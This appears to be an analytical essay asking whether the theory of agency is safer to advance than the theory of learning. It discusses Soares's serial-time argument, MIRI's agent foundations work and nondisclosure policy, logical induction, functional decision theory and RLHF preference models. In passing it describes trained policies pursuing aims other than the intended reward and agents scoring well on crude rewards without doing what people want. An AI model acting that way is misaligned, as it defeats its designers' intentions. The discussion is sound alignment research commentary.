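# Whether the theory of agency is safer to advance than the theory of learning

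## The proposed rule and what would count as evidence for it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Researchers usually distinguish it from capabilities, which are what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. For example, being able to write a computer virus is a capability, while whether the system will release one against its designers' wishes is a matter of alignment. A lot of mathematics is relevant to both, so a researcher who hopes to help with alignment has to consider whether a new result will also help somebody build a more capable system sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to align it.

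One proposed rule of thumb is that advancing the theory of agency is safer than advancing the theory of learning. The theory of agency is the mathematics of what it is to have goals, choose actions and be part of the world one acts on. The theory of learning is the mathematics of how a system improves from data. The rule makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that work on agency helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The second is that work on learning mostly makes AI more capable.

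This is a heuristic. It has no canonical statement, and the writers who come nearest to it each hold something a little different.

### Agency, learning and the line between them

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a person. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. A utility function U gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The textbook ideal agent picks the action a with the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o. Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a. Theorists of agency ask which preferences a formula like this can represent, and what happens to it when other agents can predict the agent's choice.

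The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from or how a real machine could compute the sum. Learning theory studies machines that get their abilities from data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Optimization is the study of how quickly and reliably this works. But a network can reach a low error by memorizing its examples, so theorists also study generalization, or how well the network's learning carries over to new cases. Usually many parameter settings fit the same data, and a training method's tendency to find some of them rather than others is its inductive bias.

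Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it involves both agency and learning. A program gives the agent a number, the reward, after its actions, and the algorithm changes the policy to increase total reward. In the conclusion of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes separates the question of how such a system's learning algorithm works from the question of what its reward function is. He thinks the answers are more or less independent. If so, the machinery of learning can be separated fairly cleanly from the choice of what to reward.

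The division between the two theories is less clear after training. Reward is a signal supplied by the designers' code, while utility describes what the trained agent prefers. A policy that earned high reward in training may have learned a different aim that happened to coincide with reward there, and may pursue that aim elsewhere. Whether the agent learns the intended goal is therefore a question about generalization, which belongs to learning theory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats it in roughly this way. The research questions of its Alignment Project include two from learning theory, namely which training conditions reliably push a network into one stable pattern rather than another, and whether developers could monitor the process at scale and intervene early.

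Agency theory has its own difficulty, called embedded agency. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei stands outside his environment, like someone playing a video game, and interacts with it only through fixed channels of observation and action. Emmy lives inside hers. Standard theories of rational choice, including AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, describe Alexei. They require the agent to be larger than the world it models, and they mostly leave out reasoning about oneself. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and any model she holds must include her. A real AI system is in Emmy's position because it runs on hardware that it or others can alter. Problems like Emmy's are central to agent foundations, the research programme that seeks a general mathematical account of agents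 for use in alignment.

### Who comes near the rule

Byrnes comes closest to holding both halves of the rule. He rates research programmes in stars by how much he would like to see them done. He gives minus five to working out in detail how the brain's learning algorithms function, and five to working out the innate circuits behind human social instincts, which he regards as part of the brain's reward function. His reason is that he wants people to know whether and how they can use a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the range of human intellectual ability) long before anyone can build one.

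Still, this judgement is about a particular learning algorithm and reward function, and Byrnes's other ratings don't follow the division between the two fields. He also gives five stars to proving anything rigorous about the meaning of what a system has learned from scratch. Such a theorem would concern both an agent's goals and the contents of a trained model.

Beren Millidge reaches a related view in *Math Capabilities Could Be Differentially Good For Alignment* (2026), a short piece he introduces as more or less shower thoughts. He thinks training AI models to be good at mathematics plausibly favours alignment, because capabilities progress comes mostly from more computing power, better data and trial-and-error changes to existing recipes, which rest on fairly basic college mathematics. Agent foundations, by contrast, is short of the strong mathematical ability it needs to prove things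 about unknown agents in very general settings. Millidge considers understanding close to necessary for alignment but only useful for capabilities.

That supports the agency half of the rule and undercuts the learning half. Millidge includes how neural networks learn and generalize among the things alignment researchers need to understand. He accepts that anyone who understands this can probably also improve the networks, and he calls that side effect unavoidable. He draws the line between theory and experiment, which puts learning theory on the same side as agency.

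### Differential progress

These judgements draw on an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence the order in which technologies are developed. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, describes the usual application in similar terms, with advanced AI and biotechnology as the leading examples. Differential progress extends the idea from devices to knowledge, with the aim of advancing protective knowledge faster than dangerous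 knowledge.

It is hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate, because it would help against the risks of nanotechnology. Few people would list it there now. Critics of the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles argued that this seemingly defensive technology would make the country behind it more likely to strike first. Nielsen finds that some well-informed people call a technology obviously protective while others call the same technology obviously dangerous, and he concludes that any such classification needs regular review by independent judges. A rule that classifies whole branches of mathematics this way also risks misclassifying them.

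### Soares's argument from serial time

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the fullest related argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He had often heard researchers defend their work by saying that it advances capabilities but advances alignment more, and so is good on balance. He rejects this defence because he thinks it counts the wrong thing.

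Soares classifies research by whether adding people speeds it up. Parallel work can be divided among a large team. His clearest example is the study of a finished artificial mind, where many researchers with good tools could make thousands of observations at the same time. Serial work consists of steps that have to wait for one another. He includes in this category whatever requires a theoretical understanding of minds or of optimization, or the right concepts for thinking about them. His evidence is historical and rather impressionistic. He argues that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that finding better ones takes a new generation, trained in the old machinery but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three rounds of this process, hiring more people will not complete them within five years.

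He illustrates the point with a toy model in which AGI is 26 years away and aligning it takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The remaining 100 make up four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

On these numbers, forty researchers are enough (the figure is not Soares's, but it follows from his). Four of them take one long piece each and finish after 25 years. The other thirty-six each do five short pieces in sequence, for a total of 180 pieces, or 900 person-years. They also finish after 25 years, which leaves a year to spare.

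Now suppose a project completes all 900 years of parallel work at once but also brings AGI two years closer. This removes nine-tenths of the labour, but the plan now fails because AGI arrives in year 24 and the long pieces take until year 25. If T is the time until AGI and S is the length of the longest serial chain, the quantity to protect is the margin T − S, which doesn't depend on the amount of parallel work. The project reduced that margin from 26 − 25 = 1 to 24 − 25 = −1.

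The defence that Soares rejects, which he summarises as two units of alignment progress for one of capabilities, implies a different test, based on the ratio between the two. If a unit is what a field gets done in a year, then one unit of alignment progress is 40 person-years for a field of forty researchers. The project above therefore delivers 22.5 units of alignment progress for two of capabilities, a ratio of more than eleven to one, which easily passes the test.

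The tests can also disagree the other way round. An insight might cut three years off each of the four long pieces and, like the first project, bring AGI two years closer. It would do badly on the ratio test, because it saves only 12 person-years, less than a third of one unit, for two units of capabilities. Yet the margin would grow from 1 to 24 − 22 = 2. Each researcher would have time for only four short pieces, so the parallel work would need forty-five people instead of thirty-six, but more money can solve that. If the insight shortened only three of the four long pieces, the margin would shrink to −1, because the longest chain determines when the work is finished.

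The model's result depends on how far away AGI is at the start. If AGI is ten years away, the serial work fails regardless, so losing two more years makes no difference in the model. Soares doesn't claim that 25 years is realistic; if anything, it seems fast to him. He also says that decades of remaining time would be more than his median forecast. He considers such cases because, when he imagines the future going well, he expects there to have been more time.

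### Why he makes an exception for agent foundations

Soares doesn't condemn all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He feels much more positive about some theoretical work like agent foundations, even where it carries this risk, for four reasons. First, he sees its alignment progress as far more serial than most of what the field produces. Second, if the work succeeded so far beyond his expectations that it boosted capabilities, he would also expect a large gain for alignment. A better understanding of optimization would help with a problem he considers central, which is that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations where its good behaviour does not. Third, the people who do this work don't usually publish record-breaking machine-learning results, so he trusts them more to keep a dangerous result secret. Fourth, the machine-learning field is focused on other things,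 so a leaked idea would be less likely to reach someone eager to build on it.

Only two of these four considerations depend on the mathematical content of the theory: how serial the work is and how much it would help alignment. The researchers' discretion and everyone else's inattention are facts about a small community in 2022. They would apply equally to any other obscure subject with careful researchers, and would stop holding if the subject became fashionable.

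The argument also doesn't support the part of the rule about learning theory. Soares compares agent foundations with most current alignment work, not with learning theory, and his description of serial research includes the theoretical understanding of optimization. A slow, conceptual theory of how networks generalize could have the same advantage of being serial.

Soares adds a warning that weighs against his own preference. He says unusual research is more likely to shorten timelines by a lot, if it shortens them at all. Mainstream advances tend to shorten them less, because somebody else would probably have had the same idea a few months or years later. In the toy model, a mainstream project might have an even chance of bringing AGI forward by 0.2 years, and an unusual one a one per cent chance of bringing it forward by ten (the numbers are only for illustration). The expected loss is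 0.1 years for both. With a margin of one year, though, the mainstream project can't make the plan fail by itself, while the unusual one has a one per cent chance of doing so. Mainstream projects do add up, and five that each bring AGI forward by 0.2 years would use up the margin. Soares asks both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish, and he supports agent foundations on the condition that its researchers hold back large advances that would hasten AGI.

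### Where readers pushed back

The most useful challenge in the discussion under Soares's note is that building AGI might have a serial part too. If so, research brings AGI closer mainly when it advances that part, and a project that does parallel work for both alignment and capabilities may shorten the time to AGI only a little. The commenter suspected that Soares sees few serial steps left on the capabilities side, and the disagreement does seem to depend on this. Someone who thinks AGI needs only more scale and tweaking will treat nearly any acceleration as a loss of calendar time, but someone who thinks it requires a missing concept should worry most about conceptual work, which includes agent foundations.

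Another commenter came close to reversing the rule. Apart from scaling, the work this person would call very dangerous for timelines is work on making systems goal-directed, which they also thought indispensable for any aligned AI. That is almost by definition agency research, although it is applied. Building agents can have little to do with the mathematics of what an agent is, and one has to check how closely the two are related in each case.

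Others doubted that alignment needs a comprehensive theory. They thought practical methods that work well enough for the next generation of systems might suffice, if those systems then help researchers extend the methods before the following generation arrives. If so, there is no 25-year chain, and parallel work is worth far more than the toy model implies. Soares's supporters replied that nobody yet knows how alignment would work even in principle, and that engineers can divide up a job only after someone has specified it.

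The amount of work that must be done serially may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and combining it. Anthropic's teams of cooperating AI agents are an example of this technology. Better tools of this kind might allow some of the work in Soares's serial years to be done in parallel. They would do the same for capabilities research, so it is hard to say which way the margin would move.

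### Four questions for any body of theory

None of these arguments can establish the rule by itself, because each depends on what effects theories of agency and of learning have in practice. We can partly check those effects against the historical record by asking four questions about a given theory.

1. What is the result, exactly? A theorem with stated assumptions, a definition and a regularity that someone measured in experiments can travel under the same name and have very different uses.
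2. Who used it to make AI more capable? The best evidence is a named system whose builders needed the result. A citation in the introduction of a paper is much weaker, and so is a theory that somebody fitted to a method after the method already worked.
3. Who used it to make AI safer? The same standard has to apply, or the comparison is rigged. An agenda that hopes to use a theorem for alignment one day has not yet used it.
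4. Would the capability have come anyway, and how much later? Independent discovery at about the same time suggests that a result hastened little. So does an older method that did nearly the same job, or an engineering success that came before the theory.

If the rule is right, theories of agency should have real uses in alignment and few in capabilities, except for advances that others would soon have matched. The reverse should be true of theories of learning. The strongest evidence against the rule would be a piece of agency theory that gave developers a capability years before they would otherwise have had it, but did little for alignment. A learning theory that made systems safer but hardly more capable would count against the rule's claim about learning.

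The answer to the fourth question will usually be the least certain, since nobody can rerun history without the theorem. Soares's argument also depends most on that answer, because a capability that would have arrived within months anyway reduces the margin very little, however impressive it looks. The historical record is also incomplete, since theories that led nowhere leave few traces, and this makes theory in general look more consequential than it is. When researchers keep results private, as MIRI decided to do with much of its work, a lack of known uses in capabilities research is only weak evidence that the results could not have been used there.

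## MIRI's agent foundations research and its choice not to publish

Agent foundations developed mostly at MIRI, and it fits the rule better than any other body of theory. MIRI's early history shows how hard it is to tell protective work from dangerous work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It began concentrated work on agent foundations about ten years later.

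### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers improve it, since early designs will contain mistakes. They thought people could start on some problems at once, and most of these concerned the first challenge.

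Soares and Fallenstein didn't want to rely on testing, and one of their examples shows why. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, whose task was to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter systems to find much stranger solutions, so they wanted a formal account of the problem a system is supposed to solve before anyone built the system.

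They picked problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that people couldn't safely leave to AI systems later. They also wanted "focused" tools, meaning tools useful for designing aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. That condition is close to the agency half of the rule. Their reason for it was differential progress, because they feared that people would build powerful AI long before anyone had the tools to use it safely.

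MIRI's own programme did not obviously meet the condition. MIRI compared its task to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess, which described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No machine can search the full tree, but without the idea of such a search it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut should work. This is a good argument for doing theory early. But trees and backtracking are also basic tools for people who want a computer to play chess well, and equally good foundations for general intelligence might be just as useful to people who only want more capable machines.

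### Logical induction

One topic on the agenda was logical uncertainty, the kind that more thinking could resolve without any new observation of the world. For example, someone can know exactly what a program does and still not know its output, because they haven't had time to work it out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

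*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way for a limited reasoner to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. It treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. A slow theorem prover runs alongside the market and adds to a list of proven statements every day.

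A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its performance by day n is measured by the value of its holdings under every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems proven so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them.

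To illustrate the definition, suppose a very bad market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the statement is proved, the trader can lose at most what it has spent. After that, each purchase brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit.

The same reasoning leads to a price of 10 cents for an unknown digit of π. Suppose, for illustration, that the market keeps charging 15 cents for shares in statements that particular digits of π are 7s, and that these digits are too far out for any efficient program to calculate in time. A trader sells one share in each statement. Over 1,000 statements, it collects $150, pays out about $100 because about 100 of the digits will be 7s, and keeps about $50. It can limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before taking on many new ones, and it can continue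 indefinitely. If the price is 6 cents, another trader can buy instead, spending $60 to collect about $100. One of these two strategies makes money unless the price is close to 10 cents.

A trader could still make money at 10 cents if it could efficiently pick out positions where 7s are more common. The theorem therefore assumes that no efficient method can do this, even one that uses the market's own prices. On that assumption, the market's price for the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Once the theorem prover settles a particular digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $1 or $0.

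Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. Each day their algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one, with a budget for each, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. To guarantee that these prices exist, they require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would profit at every price. If its orders had to change continuously from buying to selling, there would be some price at which it did neither.

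A surprising number of results follow from the one condition about exploitation. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor assigns high probability by day n to the program's nth output being 0, 1 or 2, possibly long before anyone could finish computing that output. Its estimates of its own probabilities also become accurate.

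The difficulty is speed. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as abysmal, and they prove that no computable formula gives the time by which the price of a theorem will be close to $1. With such a formula, one could search for a proof of any statement while also searching for a time after the formula's deadline when the price was still too low. One of the two searches would always finish, which would decide whether the statement is provable, and no algorithm can do this for every statement.

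Logical induction may also not be a theory of agency. A logical inductor improves its predictions as data arrive, but it doesn't choose actions or what to think about. The data need not be theorems, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same framework could predict the pixels of a webcam feed. By the definitions in the first section, logical induction is learning theory. It counts as agent foundations mainly because MIRI wanted to use it to describe agents that reason about themselves with limited computing power. So even in the rule's best case, one of the two best-known results seems to belong to learning theory.

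### Functional decision theory

The other result is about choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares rival theories of choice on a series of puzzles, including Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes.

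| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act that causes the best outcome. The contents of box B are already fixed, so if p is the probability that it is full, taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The agent therefore takes both, and so usually finds box B empty.

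Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Taking one box is good evidence that it is full, so the expected value of doing so is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking two boxes is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance, because with these payoffs any accuracy above 50.05 per cent favours taking one box.

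The evidential agent does worse in another puzzle, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and survival is worth $1,000,000. The evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But refusing doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, so she only loses the enjoyment of smoking.

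Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output that would lead to the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so in effect both run the same function. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who enters 6288 + 1048 on one and sees 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will show for the same sum, though neither affects the other. When an FDT agent imagines her function choosing one box, she therefore imagines the prediction changing too. The lesion contains no model of her decision, so when she imagines smoking, she leaves her chance of cancer fixed.

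Many philosophers reject this. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of the paper, considers a version in which both boxes are transparent and holds that taking both is still the rational choice, since it guarantees $1,000 more. People who take one box mostly leave richer, but on this view that doesn't make their choice rational. The dispute is about whether to judge a choice by what it adds in the agent's existing situation or by how well agents who choose that way tend to do.

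Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can invent a problem that rewards a silly rule, such as always choosing the alphabetically first option. They think Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she reasons. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) made the argument in *The Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to both older theories. FDT has therefore received attention in academic philosophy, but it is not close to being used in engineering.

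### Whether anyone used these results

There is no public evidence that any deployed or frontier AI system uses logical induction or FDT. This isn't conclusive, because companies don't publish everything about their systems, but both results have been public for about nine years or more, and there are good technical reasons for the lack of uptake. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Applying FDT requires knowing which parts of the world depend on the agent's decision function, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the lack of a method for detecting such dependencies from raw data the theory's biggest open problem. The dependencies are given in Newcomb's problem, but a working system would have to find them itself.

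This is what the agency half of the rule predicts about capabilities, but the longer-term picture is less reassuring. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their result to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out. They point out that its basic recipe, consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones while penalising complexity, is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hoped that logical induction would lead to a similar recipe for reasoning about logical facts. Such a recipe could make AI systems more capable by helping them do mathematics or predict the behaviour of code.

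There is also little evidence that either theorem has helped alignment. No known method for aligning a real system depends on either one, and the first section's standard of evidence requires an actual use. So far the rule holds here mostly because both sides of the comparison are close to zero.

### What the research was supposed to give alignment

In MIRI's 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares says the research aims at "deconfusion" rather than practical use. He means being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, he says he was confused about infinity at ten, as were the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thinks people are still confused in this way about ideas like "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system. A few years earlier, nobody could write down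 a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. Logical induction made this possible, and Soares valued that progress more than any particular theorem.

The argument has some force, since concepts sometimes have to come before methods. But it also makes the research very hard to assess from outside. If a theorem matters because it has made its authors less confused, a lack of applications is no evidence against its value, and it is hard to say what would be. Soares admits that for now people have to judge the progress mostly by abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

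One could also reasonably object that the 2014 agenda describes a different kind of machine from the ones people actually built. Soares and Fallenstein started from an agent with a utility function and a model of the world, and asked how the two fit together. One of their problems was ontology identification. Suppose an agent's goal is to make diamond, which its designers defined in terms of atoms, but its model of the world turns out to use quantum physics. The problem is to find what in the model corresponds to atoms. This problem is clear if the agent's goals and world model are separate parts. A large language model is a single network that developers first train to predict text and then adjust to behave in certain ways. Developers don't write its goals into a separate part, and whatever goals it has may be mixed up with what it knows.

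How serious this is depends on the result. It matters most for ontology identification, at least as Soares and Fallenstein posed it. It hardly affects the logical induction criterion, which concerns the pattern of a reasoner's beliefs, not how they are produced. FDT may even suit language models better than people, because a company can run any number of copies of the same model, while human twins who reason identically are hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss such twins in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who are in separate rooms. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

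Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors made a dataset of Newcomb-like questions for language models, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions of this kind to measure how alike two AI agents are. Some questions test capability, such as whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. Others test attitude, such as whether an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Similarity is the share of questions on which the two agents give the same answer. Two agents answering at random would agree about 34.1 per cent of the time, close to the one in three expected if every question had three options.

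That measure can't show whether skill in decision theory rises with general capability. Two weak models may agree because they make the same mistakes, while two strong ones may both get the capability questions right but disagree about cooperating. To find out, one would have to score the capability questions separately and compare the scores with those on a general test. The answer would matter for the rule because, if ordinary training already makes models better at this kind of reasoning, a published theory of it gives developers little that they wouldn't have had anyway. This argument doesn't extend to attitudes, since a model could understand every theory perfectly and still have to be trained to act on one of them.

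### The 2018 decision not to publish

In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares's explanation only partly supports reading this policy as an admission that the theory of agency is dangerous.

Soares didn't think the existing results were speeding anything up. Machine-learning researchers, he wrote, weren't "running around using logical induction or functional decision theory". But MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, according to Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes.

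Soares was concerned about what a successful theory might lead to later. He found it "quite plausible" that the concepts needed for alignment would boost capabilities as probability theory did, especially if others had plenty of time to develop them. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Understanding alignment might instead turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible. He also thought it very difficult to predict where a given insight would lead.

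MIRI's researchers didn't strongly hold that the theory of agency is safer to advance than the theory of learning. They treated agent foundations work as potentially relevant to capabilities until someone had shown it to be harmless. Soares adds that the danger is smaller if AGI is close, because deep learning would then produce AGI before any new theory had time to matter.

MIRI also had reasons for the policy besides danger. Soares thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that writing them up took time from research. He also reports that researchers had been shying away from new ideas because they hadn't yet thought through the consequences for capabilities. They said they could think more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a further decision. Under the policy, researchers could explore an idea first and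 consider its safety before publishing it. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty in recruiting and raising money.

It is also hard to tell whether MIRI's secrecy was mainly about its work on agency or its work on learning. Alongside agent foundations, MIRI had started new research in 2017 that involved writing a good deal of software. One strand looked for entirely new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the usual method of training a network. The alternative was meant to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but much easier to understand and align. This work would usually be classed as theory of learning, and if it succeeded, it would obviously interest anyone building AI. Some of MIRI's caution may therefore support the rule's warning about learning theory, though the general argument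 about unpredictable insights applies to agency as well.

### The change of strategy and the work since

Soares reported in December 2020 that the newer research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

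MIRI gave two main reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and in 2023 the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, with a median of nine years and a mean of 14.6. If alignment needs decades of serial work, as Soares has argued, those forecasts leave too little time unless governments first delay AGI. MIRI did not say that the theory was dangerous. One person at MIRI publicly disagreed with the new priorities and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research, partly by using its experience with agent foundations to build frameworks for regulators.

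Work on these problems continues elsewhere, often in forms closer to machine learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies Newcomb's problem in reinforcement learning and treats both causal and evidential decision theory as misrepresenting its causal structure. Its agents use infra-Bayesianism, a framework central to the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's alignment agenda. Alignment researchers want worst-case robustness, but so do companies whose products must work in unfamiliar conditions. If agents like these prove practical at scale, they will be a harder test of the rule than logical induction, which nobody has been able to use for either alignment or commercial products.

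## Preference models, from choice theory to ChatGPT

The mathematics of preference is a hard case for the rule that theories of agency do little for capabilities. Unlike logical induction and functional decision theory, which have had hardly any uses, it has had many, and alignment researchers did much of the work that made it useful. The theory began in psychology and statistics. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind later used it to train neural networks on human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT.

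### The Bradley-Terry model

The basic problem is to work out how much people value various options when all we can observe is which of two they pick. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced a scientific method for this in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that AI developers now use in 1952. Every option has a score s, and the chance that someone prefers A to B is

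P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same answer, because only the difference matters. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and equal scores give 50. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce gave a reason to expect choices to follow the formula above. Suppose the odds of someone choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Then, if every option has some chance of being chosen, we can give each one a positive weight so that its probability is proportional to its weight. When there are only two options and the weights are written as e^s, this gives the formula.

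In the terms of the first section, the score is a utility and the person choosing is a slightly unreliable agent, who usually takes the better option and does so more often when the gap is large. That puts the model on the agency side of the rule, but the model also makes strong assumptions. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores can describe someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

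### From comparisons to a trained policy

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers fit it to human comparisons by minimising −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the choice the person made. If the network scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. This step is ordinary supervised learning, so the method also needs some theory of learning.

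Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only a rough guide, especially for responses unlike the ones people compared, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the new policy, π₀ is the original one and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if the original model gives a response 1 per cent of the time and the new one gives it 10 per cent of the time, the logarithm is 2.3. With β = 0.1, that response loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the new policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from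 another.

For the best policy under this penalty, π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r/β). If two responses were equally likely at first and have rewards of 2 and 1, the new policy with β = 1 gives the better one 73 per cent of the time, as a Bradley-Terry chooser would. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

### The 2017 experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as scrambling an egg. With a crude reward formula, an agent might score well without doing what people want, and the paper connects this problem to wider concerns about misaligned AI.

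In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a person watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better clip. One network fitted a reward to these choices while the agent learned to earn that reward, and the agent's new behaviour supplied the next clips. They changed the formula slightly by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because real people still make mistakes when the gap in scores is large, while the plain formula predicts almost none.

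On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents given the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but on the driving game Enduro it did better than with the real score, because people rewarded it for any progress towards passing other cars. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that people made in less than an hour.

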